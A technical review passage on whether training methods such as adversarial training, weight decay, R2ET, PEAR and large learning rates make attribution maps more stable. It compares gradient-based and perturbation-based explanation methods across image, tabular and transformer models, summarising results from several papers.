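Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much attribution maps depend on settings that users often choose arbitrarily. They took 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks that classified all of them correctly: ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and adversarially trained versions of both. They then kept the photograph and the network fixed and changed one setting of the attribution method. These are the average structural similarities between the resulting maps, from their supplementary materials for *SAM*, where 1 means identical:

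| Setting changed | GoogLeNet, ordinary | GoogLeNet, adversarial | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion: patch size, by 1 pixel | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion: patch size, from 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad: number of noisy copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

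Changing LIME's random seed changed its map considerably on every network. Adversarial training raised the similarity between maps by about 0.12, far less than the gain for SmoothGrad on GoogLeNet. Bansal and colleagues do not count this as a consistent improvement, because their other two similarity measures did not clearly agree. One of those measures compares edge patterns and was high for all four networks. LIME divides a photograph into the same regions on every run, so the same outlines appear in every map even when the regions' scores change.

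They suggest that LIME gained little because adversarial training protected the networks against changes to individual pixels, whereas LIME greys out whole regions. The results for Meaningful Perturbation fit this explanation. This method uses gradient descent to find a small area that can be blurred to remove the evidence for the predicted class. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the search settled within about 10 steps, while on the ordinary one it kept fluctuating for hundreds. A perturbation-based method may therefore benefit much more from smoother gradients if it uses them to choose what to alter.

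For occlusion on ResNet-50, adversarial training made the maps less consistent across large changes in patch size. This may be partly because an ordinary network can score well on consistency when small patches barely affect its prediction, since the resulting maps are blank and therefore all alike. When Bansal and colleagues pasted a tennis ball 84 pixels wide onto a black background, patches of up to 29 pixels left the map blank because covering so little of the ball hardly changed the prediction.

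The number of regions in LIME seems to matter even more than the seed. Changing the number of regions made a common faithfulness score vary 130 times as much as changing the seed did. But that ratio is based on averages over all the photographs, in which random errors from the seed mostly cancel, so it overstates the difference for a single map.

These experiments show how adversarial training affects a method's dependence on its own settings, but not whether LIME's map changes less when the photograph changes. The adversarially trained networks were much less accurate over the whole ImageNet validation set, at 51% and 56%, compared with 69% and 76% for the networks without adversarial training.

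### Patches average out some noise

A study of privacy gives more evidence that patches and pixels behave differently. In *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) trained networks with differential privacy, which is meant to stop them from memorising personal data. It limits the gradient from each training example and adds random noise before every weight update. The study shows how the same change to training affects different attribution methods, although that change isn't stability training.

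One study applied nine attribution methods to networks for images and time series, and measured the roughness of each attribution map by adding up the differences between neighbouring scores. Private training made most maps rougher. Two perturbation-based methods, KernelSHAP and occlusion, had the smallest relative increases in roughness, although DeepSHAP, a gradient-based method, matched occlusion on one image architecture.

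Saifullah and colleagues' explanation for this is that occlusion and similar methods score whole patches, so random errors within a patch probably cancel. In a nearly linear model, masking a patch of 16 by 16 pixels changes the output by roughly the sum of 256 pixel effects. Equal effects that point the same way add up to 256 times the effect of one pixel, while independent errors of equal size add up to only about 16 times one error. The noise is then 16 times smaller relative to the signal than for a single pixel. If so, occlusion already avoids much of the noise that stability training removes from pixel gradients, so it has less to gain.

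A smooth map can still be unstable. Roughness describes a single map, and every pixel in a patch can get the same score even if a small shift in the input changes that score completely. Saifullah and colleagues measured stability under random input noise, but they ranked the training methods by results averaged over all the attribution methods, which hides any advantage of occlusion. They also observed that private training often changed occlusion maps significantly.

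Faithfulness mostly fell too. Relative to removing the lowest-scored features first, removing the highest-scored features first usually changed the predictions of privately trained networks less than those of ordinary networks. Some of these effects may arise because the privately trained networks learned something different, or learned less. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, private training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 87% to 59%.

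### Weight decay steadies both families

Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing amounts of weight decay, added random noise to the inputs, and measured how much the perturbation-based maps changed. Stronger weight decay made Shapley maps more stable on all four datasets: a table of wine measurements, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Occlusion and RISE showed similar trends, as did LIME, which they tested on the wine data and MNIST.

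Less sampling noise can't explain the result for wine, because the dataset has only 11 features and the scores were calculated exactly by running the model on all 2,048 subsets. Occlusion on the image datasets was also exact. Shapley values on images were estimated from 10,000 random subsets of patches, or 20,000 for ImageNette.

Smaller outputs could explain part of the gain, since they shrink the distance between maps but not the changes in rank. When the trained coefficients of a logistic regression were multiplied by factors from 0.05 to 2, the largest observed changes in the map grew in proportion to the factor. On the wine data and MNIST, however, rank correlation also improved with weight decay, so smaller outputs don't explain all of the gain there.

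This is probably the best evidence that one change to training can help both families of methods, since weight decay also made gradient maps more stable in experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues. It didn't reduce accuracy much, except on ImageNette, where strong weight decay hurt ResNet-50. The noise was random, so an attribution attack might still cause larger changes.

### Training on one method's maps and testing another's

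Weight decay uses no attribution method. A July 2026 preprint, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, allows a more direct comparison between training on gradient maps and training on a perturbation-based method. The aim is consistency under a geometric change $t$, such as flipping an image from left to right:

$$\phi(t(x)) \approx t(\phi(x))$$

If a network recognises a dog by its head, it should still use the head after the picture is flipped, even though the head is now on the other side. This differs from the stability discussed so far because a flip is a large, visible change.

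Their attribution method, LIMA, starts with a black image and reveals one region at a time. At each step it tries the remaining candidates and keeps the one with the highest total of three scores:

- the probability of the predicted class when only the chosen regions are visible
- the network's confidence on that partial image
- 1 minus the probability of the class when the chosen regions are missing from the full image

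It stops when the first score reaches 0.7. The chosen regions, in order, are the explanation.

During training, the network has to produce the same order on the transformed image. Let $r_i^*$ be the region that corresponds to the original choice at step $i$, and $q_i(r)$ the total score after adding region $r$ at that step. The main penalty is

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_{r \ne r_i^*} \max\big(0,\; q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + m\big)$$

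where the inner sum covers the remaining regions, $N$ is the number of comparisons and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.2, for example, a rival region at 1.7 adds a penalty of 0.1 if the correct region scores 1.8. A second penalty applies if the final set of regions doesn't bring the class probability to 0.7 on the transformed image. Both apply only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area.

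Jiao and colleagues compared this with two earlier objectives, GC and CGC, which make gradient-based maps consistent. For these they used Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method for transformers. The results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 100 ImageNet classes were:

| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
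| GC | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| LIMA-based | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

Insertion is the average class probability as LIMA reveals regions in order, and deletion is the same average as it removes them from the full image. Stability is the overlap between the two sets of regions chosen before and after a flip, divided by the area they cover together. If together they cover more than two thirds of the image, the stability score is multiplied by the share of the image left uncovered.

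LIMA produced the maps for all three measures, so the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 is a gain under the same method used in training. The GC and CGC rows test transfer, because those models were trained on gradient maps. Their stability under LIMA was unchanged or slightly lower than the baseline's. A larger transformer, ViT-L/16, showed the same pattern: 0.15 for the baseline, 0.15 for GC, 0.13 for CGC and 0.23 for LIMA-based training.

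This is evidence against transfer from gradient maps to a perturbation-based method, but it is incomplete because Jiao and colleagues don't report the stability of the Grad-ECLIP maps. GC and CGC may not have improved stability even under the method they trained on, in which case there was no gain to transfer.

The gain for LIMA itself may also be smaller than it appears. Before training, the chosen regions covered 55% of the image on average. Two areas of that size placed independently would score about 0.38 for overlap, but the penalty for covering too much of the image reduces this to 0.08. The average area after training is 24%, 31% or 37%, depending on the table in the preprint. Areas of those sizes would score between 0.14 and 0.23 by chance, and the penalty would not apply. Choosing smaller regions could therefore account for much of the improvement. The preprint still contains drafting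 notes, so the figures may change.

The gain in insertion isn't independent of the training either, because the second penalty directly rewards a high class probability when only a few regions are visible. But training on masked images may be why the method works where gradient training didn't. Perturbation-based methods depend on these images, and training near the original images doesn't cover them. Other methods that mask regions, such as occlusion, might also benefit, but Jiao and colleagues didn't test their stability.

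In the other direction, they checked whether LIMA-based training helped Grad-ECLIP maps locate the labelled object. On ViT-B/16, one localisation score fell from 0.866 to 0.864 and another rose from 0.740 to 0.750. They call the transfer partial. LIMA-based training of ViT-B on ImageNet took 5.4 hours for one epoch, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training, even though they applied the penalty only once every 20 steps.

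A similar limit appears in explanatory interactive learning, where a person marks the parts of an image that a model should ignore and training penalises attribution there. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) tested this on small images with an added decoy that the model should not use. A "wrong reason" score measures how strongly an attribution map still highlights the decoy. The corrections mainly improved this score for maps from the attribution method used in training.

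Combining several correction methods helped, but LIME's wrong-reason score barely changed. With two methods that didn't use Grad-CAM, the score was 21% for Grad-CAM and 27% for LIME. Adding a third that did use Grad-CAM lowered Grad-CAM's score to 2%, but LIME's only to 26%. Some of LIME's remaining score may come from its own noise, or from regions that contain both the decoy and something useful.

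This experiment is relevant to transfer because it shows that training can correct one method's maps while another method still highlights the same wrong feature. For instance, a gradient penalty can make the output insensitive to tiny changes in the decoy even if removing the decoy entirely would still change the prediction. The experiment doesn't measure stability, though, because it doesn't compare maps before and after a small input change.

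### Smoothing the model against masking

One could make the model less sensitive to masking instead of training on each attribution method in turn. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) prove that relaxed forms of stability hold if the model's output changes slowly enough as features are masked. Their smoothing method gives any classifier this property and works with any attribution method. They tested it on image and language models with attribution methods including LIME and SHAP.

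A model can get this property by averaging its class probabilities over random masks. Suppose each mask keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$. Switching one feature on or off affects the output only under masks that keep that feature, so it cannot change any averaged class probability by more than $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 1/8$ and the predicted class leads by 0.6, each switch can reduce the lead by at most 0.25. The prediction therefore stays the same after any two switches, but a third could change it.

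A stronger guarantee requires a smaller $\lambda$, which leaves the classifier with fewer visible features and is likely to make it less accurate. Estimating the average also takes many runs. If LIME uses 1,000 masked copies and each smoothed prediction takes 64 runs, one explanation needs 64,000 runs of the original network. The map explains the smoothed model, whose predictions may differ from the original's.

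The property also stabilizes predictions more directly than it stabilizes feature rankings. With $\lambda = 1/8$, occluding a single feature must give it a score between −0.125 and 0.125, but two nearly tied features can still swap order.

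## Does it work on tabular data?

A table may have only 16 columns, each with its own meaning, whereas an image has thousands of pixels that mean little individually. People read a table's attribution map as a list of reasons, so if "missed payments" drops out of the top three, a rejected applicant gets a different reason for the refusal. Stable maps matter at least as much for tables as for images, but several assumptions behind stability training hold only for images.

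### What changes with tables

Attribution maps overlap more by chance when the data has few columns. Two unrelated orderings of $d$ features share, on average, $k/d$ of their top $k$. This expected overlap is 3% for the top 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, but 50% for the top 8 of 16 columns. A top-8 intersection of 80% on those columns is therefore much less impressive than the same score on an image.

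It is also unclear what counts as a small change in a table. Researchers usually rescale the columns so that they vary by similar amounts. If the standard deviation is 20,000 dollars for income and 10 years for age, a change of 0.1 after rescaling means 2,000 dollars or one year. Anyone reading an application could see either change, so the question is whether two applicants who differ by that much should get the same explanation. The answer may differ from column to column.

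Categorical features cause another problem. A program typically turns marital status into several yes-or-no columns, such as (1, 0, 0) for "married" and (0, 1, 0) for "single". The gradient at (1, 0, 0) measures the effect of a tiny change in these values, but an applicant can only switch from one category to another, and the gradient may predict the effect of that switch badly. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero starts from (0, 0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any marital status.

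Categorical features are also why Ivankay and colleagues object to ART's comparison of the gradient with the input. One can still calculate the cosine between the two from yes-or-no columns, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. Suppose a model adds up two columns, "employed" and "owns a home", and an applicant has (1, 1). The gradient is also (1, 1), so the cosine is 1, the highest possible value. If the second column is instead "does not own a home", the same applicant has (1, 0), and a model that gives the same scores has the gradient (1, −1). The cosine falls to 0.71, although nothing about the applicant or the decision has changed. Ivankay and colleagues' own framework, FAR, avoids this problem by comparing attribution maps with each other, but they tested it only on images.

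Many people use ensembles of decision trees, such as XGBoost, for tabular data, and these can't be trained with gradient-based objectives. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) admit that most data scientists may be unlikely to choose a neural network for tabular data. All the experiments below trained neural networks, so their results may not help people who use trees.

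### Wider gaps between the scores

The most direct test of transfer on tables uses the rank-preserving method R2ET. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, number the features from the highest score to the lowest and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x \Big[\, \ell(x, y) - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{d} \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)\big) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\| \,\Big]$$

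where $\phi$ is the input gradient and $H$ its Hessian. The double sum widens the gap between each of the top $k$ features and each of the others. The last term penalises curvature, and a gap-only version of R2ET leaves it out. Since nobody knows the correct ranking, each training step tries to preserve the ranking from the step before. This takes two extra backward passes per example and no search for altered inputs.

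They also prove that the order of the features can't change as long as the input change $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \le \min_{i,j} \frac{\phi_i(x) - \phi_j(x)}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|}$$

Here $H_i$ is the rate at which the score of feature $i$ changes as the input moves, and $i$ ranks above $j$. If the smallest gap between scores is 0.10 and the rates differ by at most 0.5, no change to the input shorter than 0.2 can reorder the features. Doubling the model's output would double both the gap and the rates, so scaling up the output doesn't raise the ratio. The ratio would therefore be the better training target, but they found that training on it was less stable and converged more slowly.

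Their three tables are Adult, which asks whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, Bank, from a marketing campaign, and COMPAS, on criminal reoffending. They coded these into 28, 18 and 16 features and trained small networks on them. Their attack tries to push the top 8 features below the rest without changing the prediction. The R2ET models used only the plain gradient in training, so their scores under SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients measure transfer. The top-8 intersections after the attack, in percent, were:

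| Table and attribution method | Ordinary | Weight decay | Softplus | Adversarial | R2ET | Gap-only R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, input gradient | 87.6 | 91.7 | 97.4 | 68.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
| Adult, SmoothGrad | 94.0 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 76.6 | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| Adult, Integrated Gradients | 71.8 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| Bank, input gradient | 83.0 | 82.4 | 95.4 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
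| Bank, SmoothGrad | 90.0 | 91.3 | 96.7 | 85.9 | 88.9 | 100.0 |
| Bank, Integrated Gradients | 88.1 | 85.7 | 99.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS, input gradient | 84.2 | 87.7 | 99.5 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| COMPAS, SmoothGrad | 92.9 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| COMPAS, Integrated Gradients | 94.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 |

(The adversarial version is a fast one that trains on inputs altered to scramble the feature ranking.)

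Gap-only R2ET made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad more stable on all three tabular datasets. It also made Integrated Gradients more stable on Bank, but slightly less stable on COMPAS and much less stable on Adult. All eight alternatives to ordinary training that Chen, Guo and colleagues tested on Adult made Integrated Gradients less stable, although most made the plain gradient more stable. They claim that R2ET and its variants consistently score highest whichever attribution method is used, but in their own Adult results, the ordinary network scores highest under Integrated Gradients.

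One likely reason is that Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by its distance from the baseline (zero in these tests), which can narrow the gaps that R2ET widened. Yes-or-no columns make this worse, since every "no" gets a score of 0. If an applicant has only six non-zero columns, all the others tie for the last two places in the top 8, and a tiny change decides which ones fill them. This could explain why even the ordinary network scores low on Adult, but not why other training lowered the score further.

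Softplus activations did almost as well as the best version of R2ET on Adult and better than every version on COMPAS. They also protected the very top of the list on COMPAS, where the intersection at $k = 2$ was 66% for the ordinary network, 79% for R2ET, 84% for gap-only R2ET and 100% for both Softplus and weight decay. Changing the activation function may be enough for a small table.

Chen, Guo and colleagues recommend gap-only R2ET for data with few features, but the advice rests on the same three datasets, and Bank is a weak test case. The ordinary network's AUC on Bank was only 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They also found that retraining an ordinary network with gap-only R2ET for at most 10 passes through the data was enough to reach 100% on Adult and Bank and 98% on COMPAS under the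 plain gradient.

The effect on faithfulness was mixed. The test removed features, starting with those ranked highest in the map, until the prediction flipped, so a smaller share removed means a more faithful map. With gap-only R2ET, the share fell from 24% to 13% on Adult, rose from 23% to 34% on Bank and stayed at 17% on COMPAS.

The results depended heavily on the choice of attack. An attack that maximised the squared distance between the two maps left the ordinary network's top-8 intersection on COMPAS at 99.7%, while the ranking attack reduced it to 84.2%. As the paper defines them, the ranking attack's objective and constraints don't restrict yes-or-no columns to valid values. The attack could take 1,000 steps of 0.001, so it may have produced inputs that no real person could have.

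### The same training on images and brain networks

The transfer to Integrated Gradients was more consistent outside tables. Chen, Guo and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two inputs belong to the same class, using pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST and two collections of brain networks, ADHD and BP. In the brain networks, the input is a graph of connected regions. These are the top-50 intersections under the ranking attack, in percent, for ordinary training and then for R2ET:

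| Data | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 59.0 → 85.7 | 67.9 → 88.5 | 82.8 → 90.4 |
| ADHD | 45.5 → 71.6 | 39.0 → 67.2 | 56.9 → 65.8 |
| BP | 69.4 → 71.5 | 59.6 → 64.0 | 60.8 → 65.0 |

On MNIST, R2ET closed 65% of the gap to perfect stability under the plain gradient, 64% under SmoothGrad and 44% under Integrated Gradients. On ADHD, it closed 48%, 46% and 21%. It makes sense that nearly all of the gain carried over to SmoothGrad and less to Integrated Gradients, because SmoothGrad, like the plain gradient, doesn't multiply by the input. On BP, there was little gain under the plain gradient to carry over.

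For CIFAR-10 they report only the plain gradient's result, which rose from 66.5% to 75.0%. A variant that compares only the $k$ pairs of features nearest the cut-off reached 78.0%. On ROCT, a set of medical scans, they scored 512 neurons near the end of the network instead of pixels, and adapted the objective to those scores. Training against the ranking attack raised the top-50 intersection under that attack from 71.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it under the squared-distance attack from 77.7% to 70.9%.

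An earlier version, *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023), covered seven datasets of the same three kinds (tables, images and graphs). All these results concern gradients or neuron activations, so they don't show whether R2ET would stabilise LIME or KernelSHAP on a table.

### Guaranteed limits on the gradient

An attack can miss the input change that alters an explanation most. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) calculate a limit on the alteration that no attack can exceed. They give every feature a range of permitted values and pass these ranges through the network, forward and then backward, to get a range for each entry of the gradient. This suits tabular data well because each column's range can have its own width, and a width of zero keeps a column fixed.

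An example is $f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6. If $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, $x_1 - x_2$ is always positive, so the gradient is (3, −3) throughout and the explanation can't change. If $x_2$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, $x_1 - x_2$ can have either sign. The calculation then gives only a range of 0 to 3 for the first entry of the gradient.

With $\delta_i$ for the width of the range for entry $i$ of the gradient, the training loss is

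$$\ell(x, y) + \alpha \sum_i \delta_i$$

A low penalty means the model is nearly linear over the whole permitted region. The calculation takes about as much compute as four forward passes. The computed ranges always contain the true ranges but may be much wider, so a failed certificate doesn't prove a map is unstable.

Wicker and colleagues tested this on Adult and on German Credit, which rates people as good or bad credit risks. The attacker tries to make the gradient falsely show gender among the five most important features. On Adult, the attack worked against ordinary networks and those trained with a penalty on the gradient's length. On German Credit, all the networks resisted it better. Certified training gave the best protection on both datasets without reducing accuracy, and only it produced useful guarantees. This shows that stability training can work on tabular data, but the experiment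 used only the input gradient, so it doesn't test whether the stability carries over to other attribution methods.

A second experiment is closer to a test of faithfulness. The researchers made the training labels unfair by assigning more positive labels to a majority group and more negative labels to a minority, then measured what share of the gradient fell on the sensitive feature. This share was higher with certified training, which they interpret as better detection of bias. It could also mean that the certified networks relied more on the sensitive feature, since networks trained differently can learn different things from the same labels.

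On images, the guarantees reduce accuracy somewhat. On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 increase in the change permitted during training. On small medical images, it fell by about 3% for chest X-rays, 5% for skin conditions and 20% for blood cells. The method can't yet handle pooling layers, batch normalisation or networks as large as VGG16. Small networks for tabular data avoid most of these limits.

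### Training two methods to agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues address a different problem that often comes up with tables, where LIME and SHAP can give different reasons for the same loan decision. Their method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularizer), trains the model so that attribution methods agree more. They measure this agreement but not stability, since they never compare attributions before and after a small input change.

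The loss combines the classification loss with two correlations between the maps of a chosen pair of methods:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell - \lambda \big(\mu\, s + (1 - \mu)\, p\big)$$

Here $p$ is the Pearson correlation of the raw scores and $s$ is the Spearman correlation of the features' ranks by absolute score. The paper prints a plus sign before the correlations. Minimising that version would make the two maps less correlated, so the formula above uses a minus sign. Agreement rose in the experiments, which suggests that the code did too.

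The Pearson and Spearman correlations each miss differences that the other detects. For the maps (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3), Pearson is 0.999 because the first feature dominates, but Spearman is only 0.2. For (3, 2, 1) and (−3, −2, −1), Spearman is 1 because it ignores the signs, while Pearson is −1. Spearman had three quarters of the weight in most experiments, and a smooth approximation with useful derivatives replaced the exact ranks.

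The training pair was the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, chosen because both are differentiable. The three datasets, Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity, have six or seven features each. All the networks had three hidden layers of 100 units each. On California Housing with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% for the training pair. For SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was in the loss, it rose from 56% to 79%.

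Unrelated orderings would agree on 50% of pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME agreed little more often than by chance on the ordinary network. Seven features make 21 pairs, and agreement rose from 12 of them to about 17. Training on gradients therefore helped a perturbation-based method, though only in its agreement with SmoothGrad. LIME's random sampling probably limits how high that agreement can rise.

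Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points at $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Table | Linear model | Ordinary network | PEAR, λ = 0.5 | PEAR, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss acceptable as long as the network beats a linear model, which is easier to explain. They say all their networks do, but on California Housing, training with the Pearson correlation alone gave 80.3% at $\lambda = 0.5$, lower than the linear model's score.

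Two methods could also agree because both explanations have become meaningless. To check this, the researchers added as many random columns as real ones and counted how often at least one random column ranked in the top five. Random rankings would put one there over 98% of the time. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, PEAR reduced the rate from 43.1% to 0.1%. Across all 18 combinations of six attribution methods and three datasets, the rate fell in 12, stayed the same in one and rose in five.

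All five increases were on California Housing, the table with the large gain in agreement. The biggest was for SHAP, from 8.7% to 20.4%. The PEAR paper reports no systematic increase and concludes that PEAR doesn't corrupt the explanations. The explanations clearly aren't meaningless, but SHAP may have become less faithful on California Housing. The test also can't show whether the explanations rank the real columns correctly.

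They then asked whether PEAR works simply by making the network more linear. PEAR did make it more linear, since a linear function fitted the network's output on random planes through three data points better as $\lambda$ increased. On Electricity, training with weight decay instead of PEAR improved the linear fit by a similar amount but hardly changed agreement, so they conclude that linearity alone isn't enough to increase agreement.

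The earlier example of $2x_1 + x_2$ supports that conclusion, because two methods can rank its features differently even though it is exactly linear. The experiment is weaker evidence, because it measures the fit by average absolute error. Weight decay tends to shrink a network's outputs, and halving every output halves this error without making the network any more linear.

The weight-decay result still helps distinguish agreement from stability, because weight decay did make LIME and Shapley maps more stable on Lin and colleagues' wine data. The results come from different tables and networks, but together they suggest that training can make each method's map more stable without making the maps more similar to each other.

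## Does the gain hold across architectures, and for attention maps?

The experiments on tabular data used small fully connected networks, and most of those on images used convolutional ones. Vision transformers, which rely on attention, usually have smooth activations already, so a remedy for the jumps in ReLU's gradient may help them little. Their attention weights also give users a kind of map that convolutional networks can't provide.

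In a preprint from May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues directly compared a convolutional network (ResNet-50) with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), both trained on ImageNette. For each network, they trained an ordinary version and six versions meant to have more stable maps.

### The same six changes on two networks

The six changes were:

- smooth activations from the start, with Softplus replacing ReLU in the ResNet and GELU replacing it in the transformer
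- the same swap, made only after training
- a gradient penalty, which adds the squared length of the input gradient of the correct class's log-probability to the loss
- adversarial training
- sharpness-aware minimisation, which finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most and then updates the weights to lower the loss there
- a large learning rate, which makes each weight update bigger, close to the size at which training breaks down

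To measure stability, they searched for the input change $\delta$ that turns the map furthest:

$$R = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \left\{ \left\| \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|} - \frac{\phi(x+\delta)}{\|\phi(x+\delta)\|} \right\| - \gamma \, \|l(x) - l(x+\delta)\| \right\}$$

Both maps have length 1 after the division, so only their directions matter. If $\alpha$ is the angle between them, the first term equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, which is 0 for maps that point the same way, 1.41 for maps at right angles and 2 for exact opposites. The second term discourages changes in the log-probabilities $l$, but $\gamma$ is only 0.0001, so it doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. $R$ measures sensitivity, so lower is better. These are the averages over 500 images for the plain input gradient:

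| Version | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
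| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

With the large learning rate, the typical change in direction fell from about 36 degrees to 6 on ResNet-50, but only from 6 degrees to 4 on ViT-B/16. Stability therefore improved on both architectures, but the ordinary transformer had much less room to improve because it was already about as stable as the best usable ResNets. The gradient penalty did about as well as the large learning rate and gave slightly higher accuracy, but training took roughly four times as long.

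Replacing ReLU with Softplus after training gave the lowest sensitivity on both networks, but it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Softplus with $\beta = 1$ outputs 0.69 at an input of zero, where ReLU outputs 0, and this error builds up over 50 layers. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy by using Softplus only to compute the map, but here the map would describe a network that classifies no better than chance.

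The standard transformer probably has even less to gain than the table suggests. Mehrpanah and colleagues used ReLU activations in their ordinary ViT-B/16 to measure the effect of changing them. Vision transformers normally use GELU, so the version with smooth activations from the start is closest to what most people use. Its sensitivity was already 0.07, the same as with the large learning rate.

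The choice of settings also favours the large learning rate. On ResNet-50, ordinary training used a rate of 0.005 and reached a lower accuracy than the large-rate version, which used 0.5. Someone who tuned the rate for accuracy alone might well have picked the larger one anyway. The researchers also selected the adversarial training settings mainly for accuracy. As a result, the largest permitted change on ResNet-50 was 0.0001, at least 300 times smaller than the 8/255 used with ART. The table therefore provides little evidence of how adversarial training of the usual strength would compare.

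### Why a large learning rate might lower input curvature

The explanation starts with how a large learning rate rules out sharp minima, where the loss has high curvature in the weights. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is a single weight and $h$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1 - \eta h)\,\theta$, which is closer to zero only if $h < 2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.005, training can settle in a minimum with a curvature of up to 400, but at 0.5 it leaves any minimum with a curvature above 4. For real networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues rely on an earlier result that puts the same limit, $2/\eta$, on the total curvature over all weights.

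The next step goes from the weights to the input. If a model multiplies its input by a weight and then applies any smooth function, $z = g(\theta x)$, the chain rule gives

$$\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^2 = \frac{x^2}{\theta^2} \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^2$$

An output that responds weakly to the weight must therefore also respond weakly to the input, unless $x^2/\theta^2$ is small. In a deep network, a sum over the layers, $c$, takes the place of $x^2/\theta^2$, and the equation becomes an inequality. Close to a minimum, the curvature of the loss comes mostly from products of these first derivatives, so the two steps combine to

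$$\text{largest input curvature} \le \frac{2}{\eta\, c}$$

In Proposition 1, they conclude that a larger learning rate leads, on average, to lower input curvature. They assume that training has nearly converged, that the loss has second derivatives, and that $c$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the last assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where $c$ rose with the learning rate.

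But a lower ceiling doesn't imply a lower curvature. According to the proof, the gap between ceiling and curvature shrinks as the learning rate grows, which by itself would raise the curvature. Take $c = 1$. At a rate of 0.2, the ceiling is 10, and with a gap of 9 the curvature is 1. At a rate of 0.5, the ceiling is 4, but if the gap has shrunk to 1, the curvature is 3. The conclusion needs the further assumption that the gap shrinks more slowly than the ceiling.

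The proposition is therefore better read as a reason to expect the effect than as proof. The experiments support the effect more directly. On ResNet-50, gradient length and sensitivity both fell as the learning rate rose, although rates that were too large made the maps less stable again. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried weight decay, which affected curvature far less than the learning rate did. They caution that the argument may fail for adaptive optimisers, which choose a separate step size for each weight and are the usual choice for transformers.

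They trained the transformer with a learning rate of 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier, because a single large rate made training diverge. They trace the divergence to the classifier, whose curvature grows with the squared length of the features it receives.

### Other gradient-based methods and smaller datasets

The theory concerns the plain gradient, but the experiments covered five more gradient-based methods and two more datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The latter also has ten classes of small photographs, but much less training data. The sensitivities before and after the switch to a large learning rate were:

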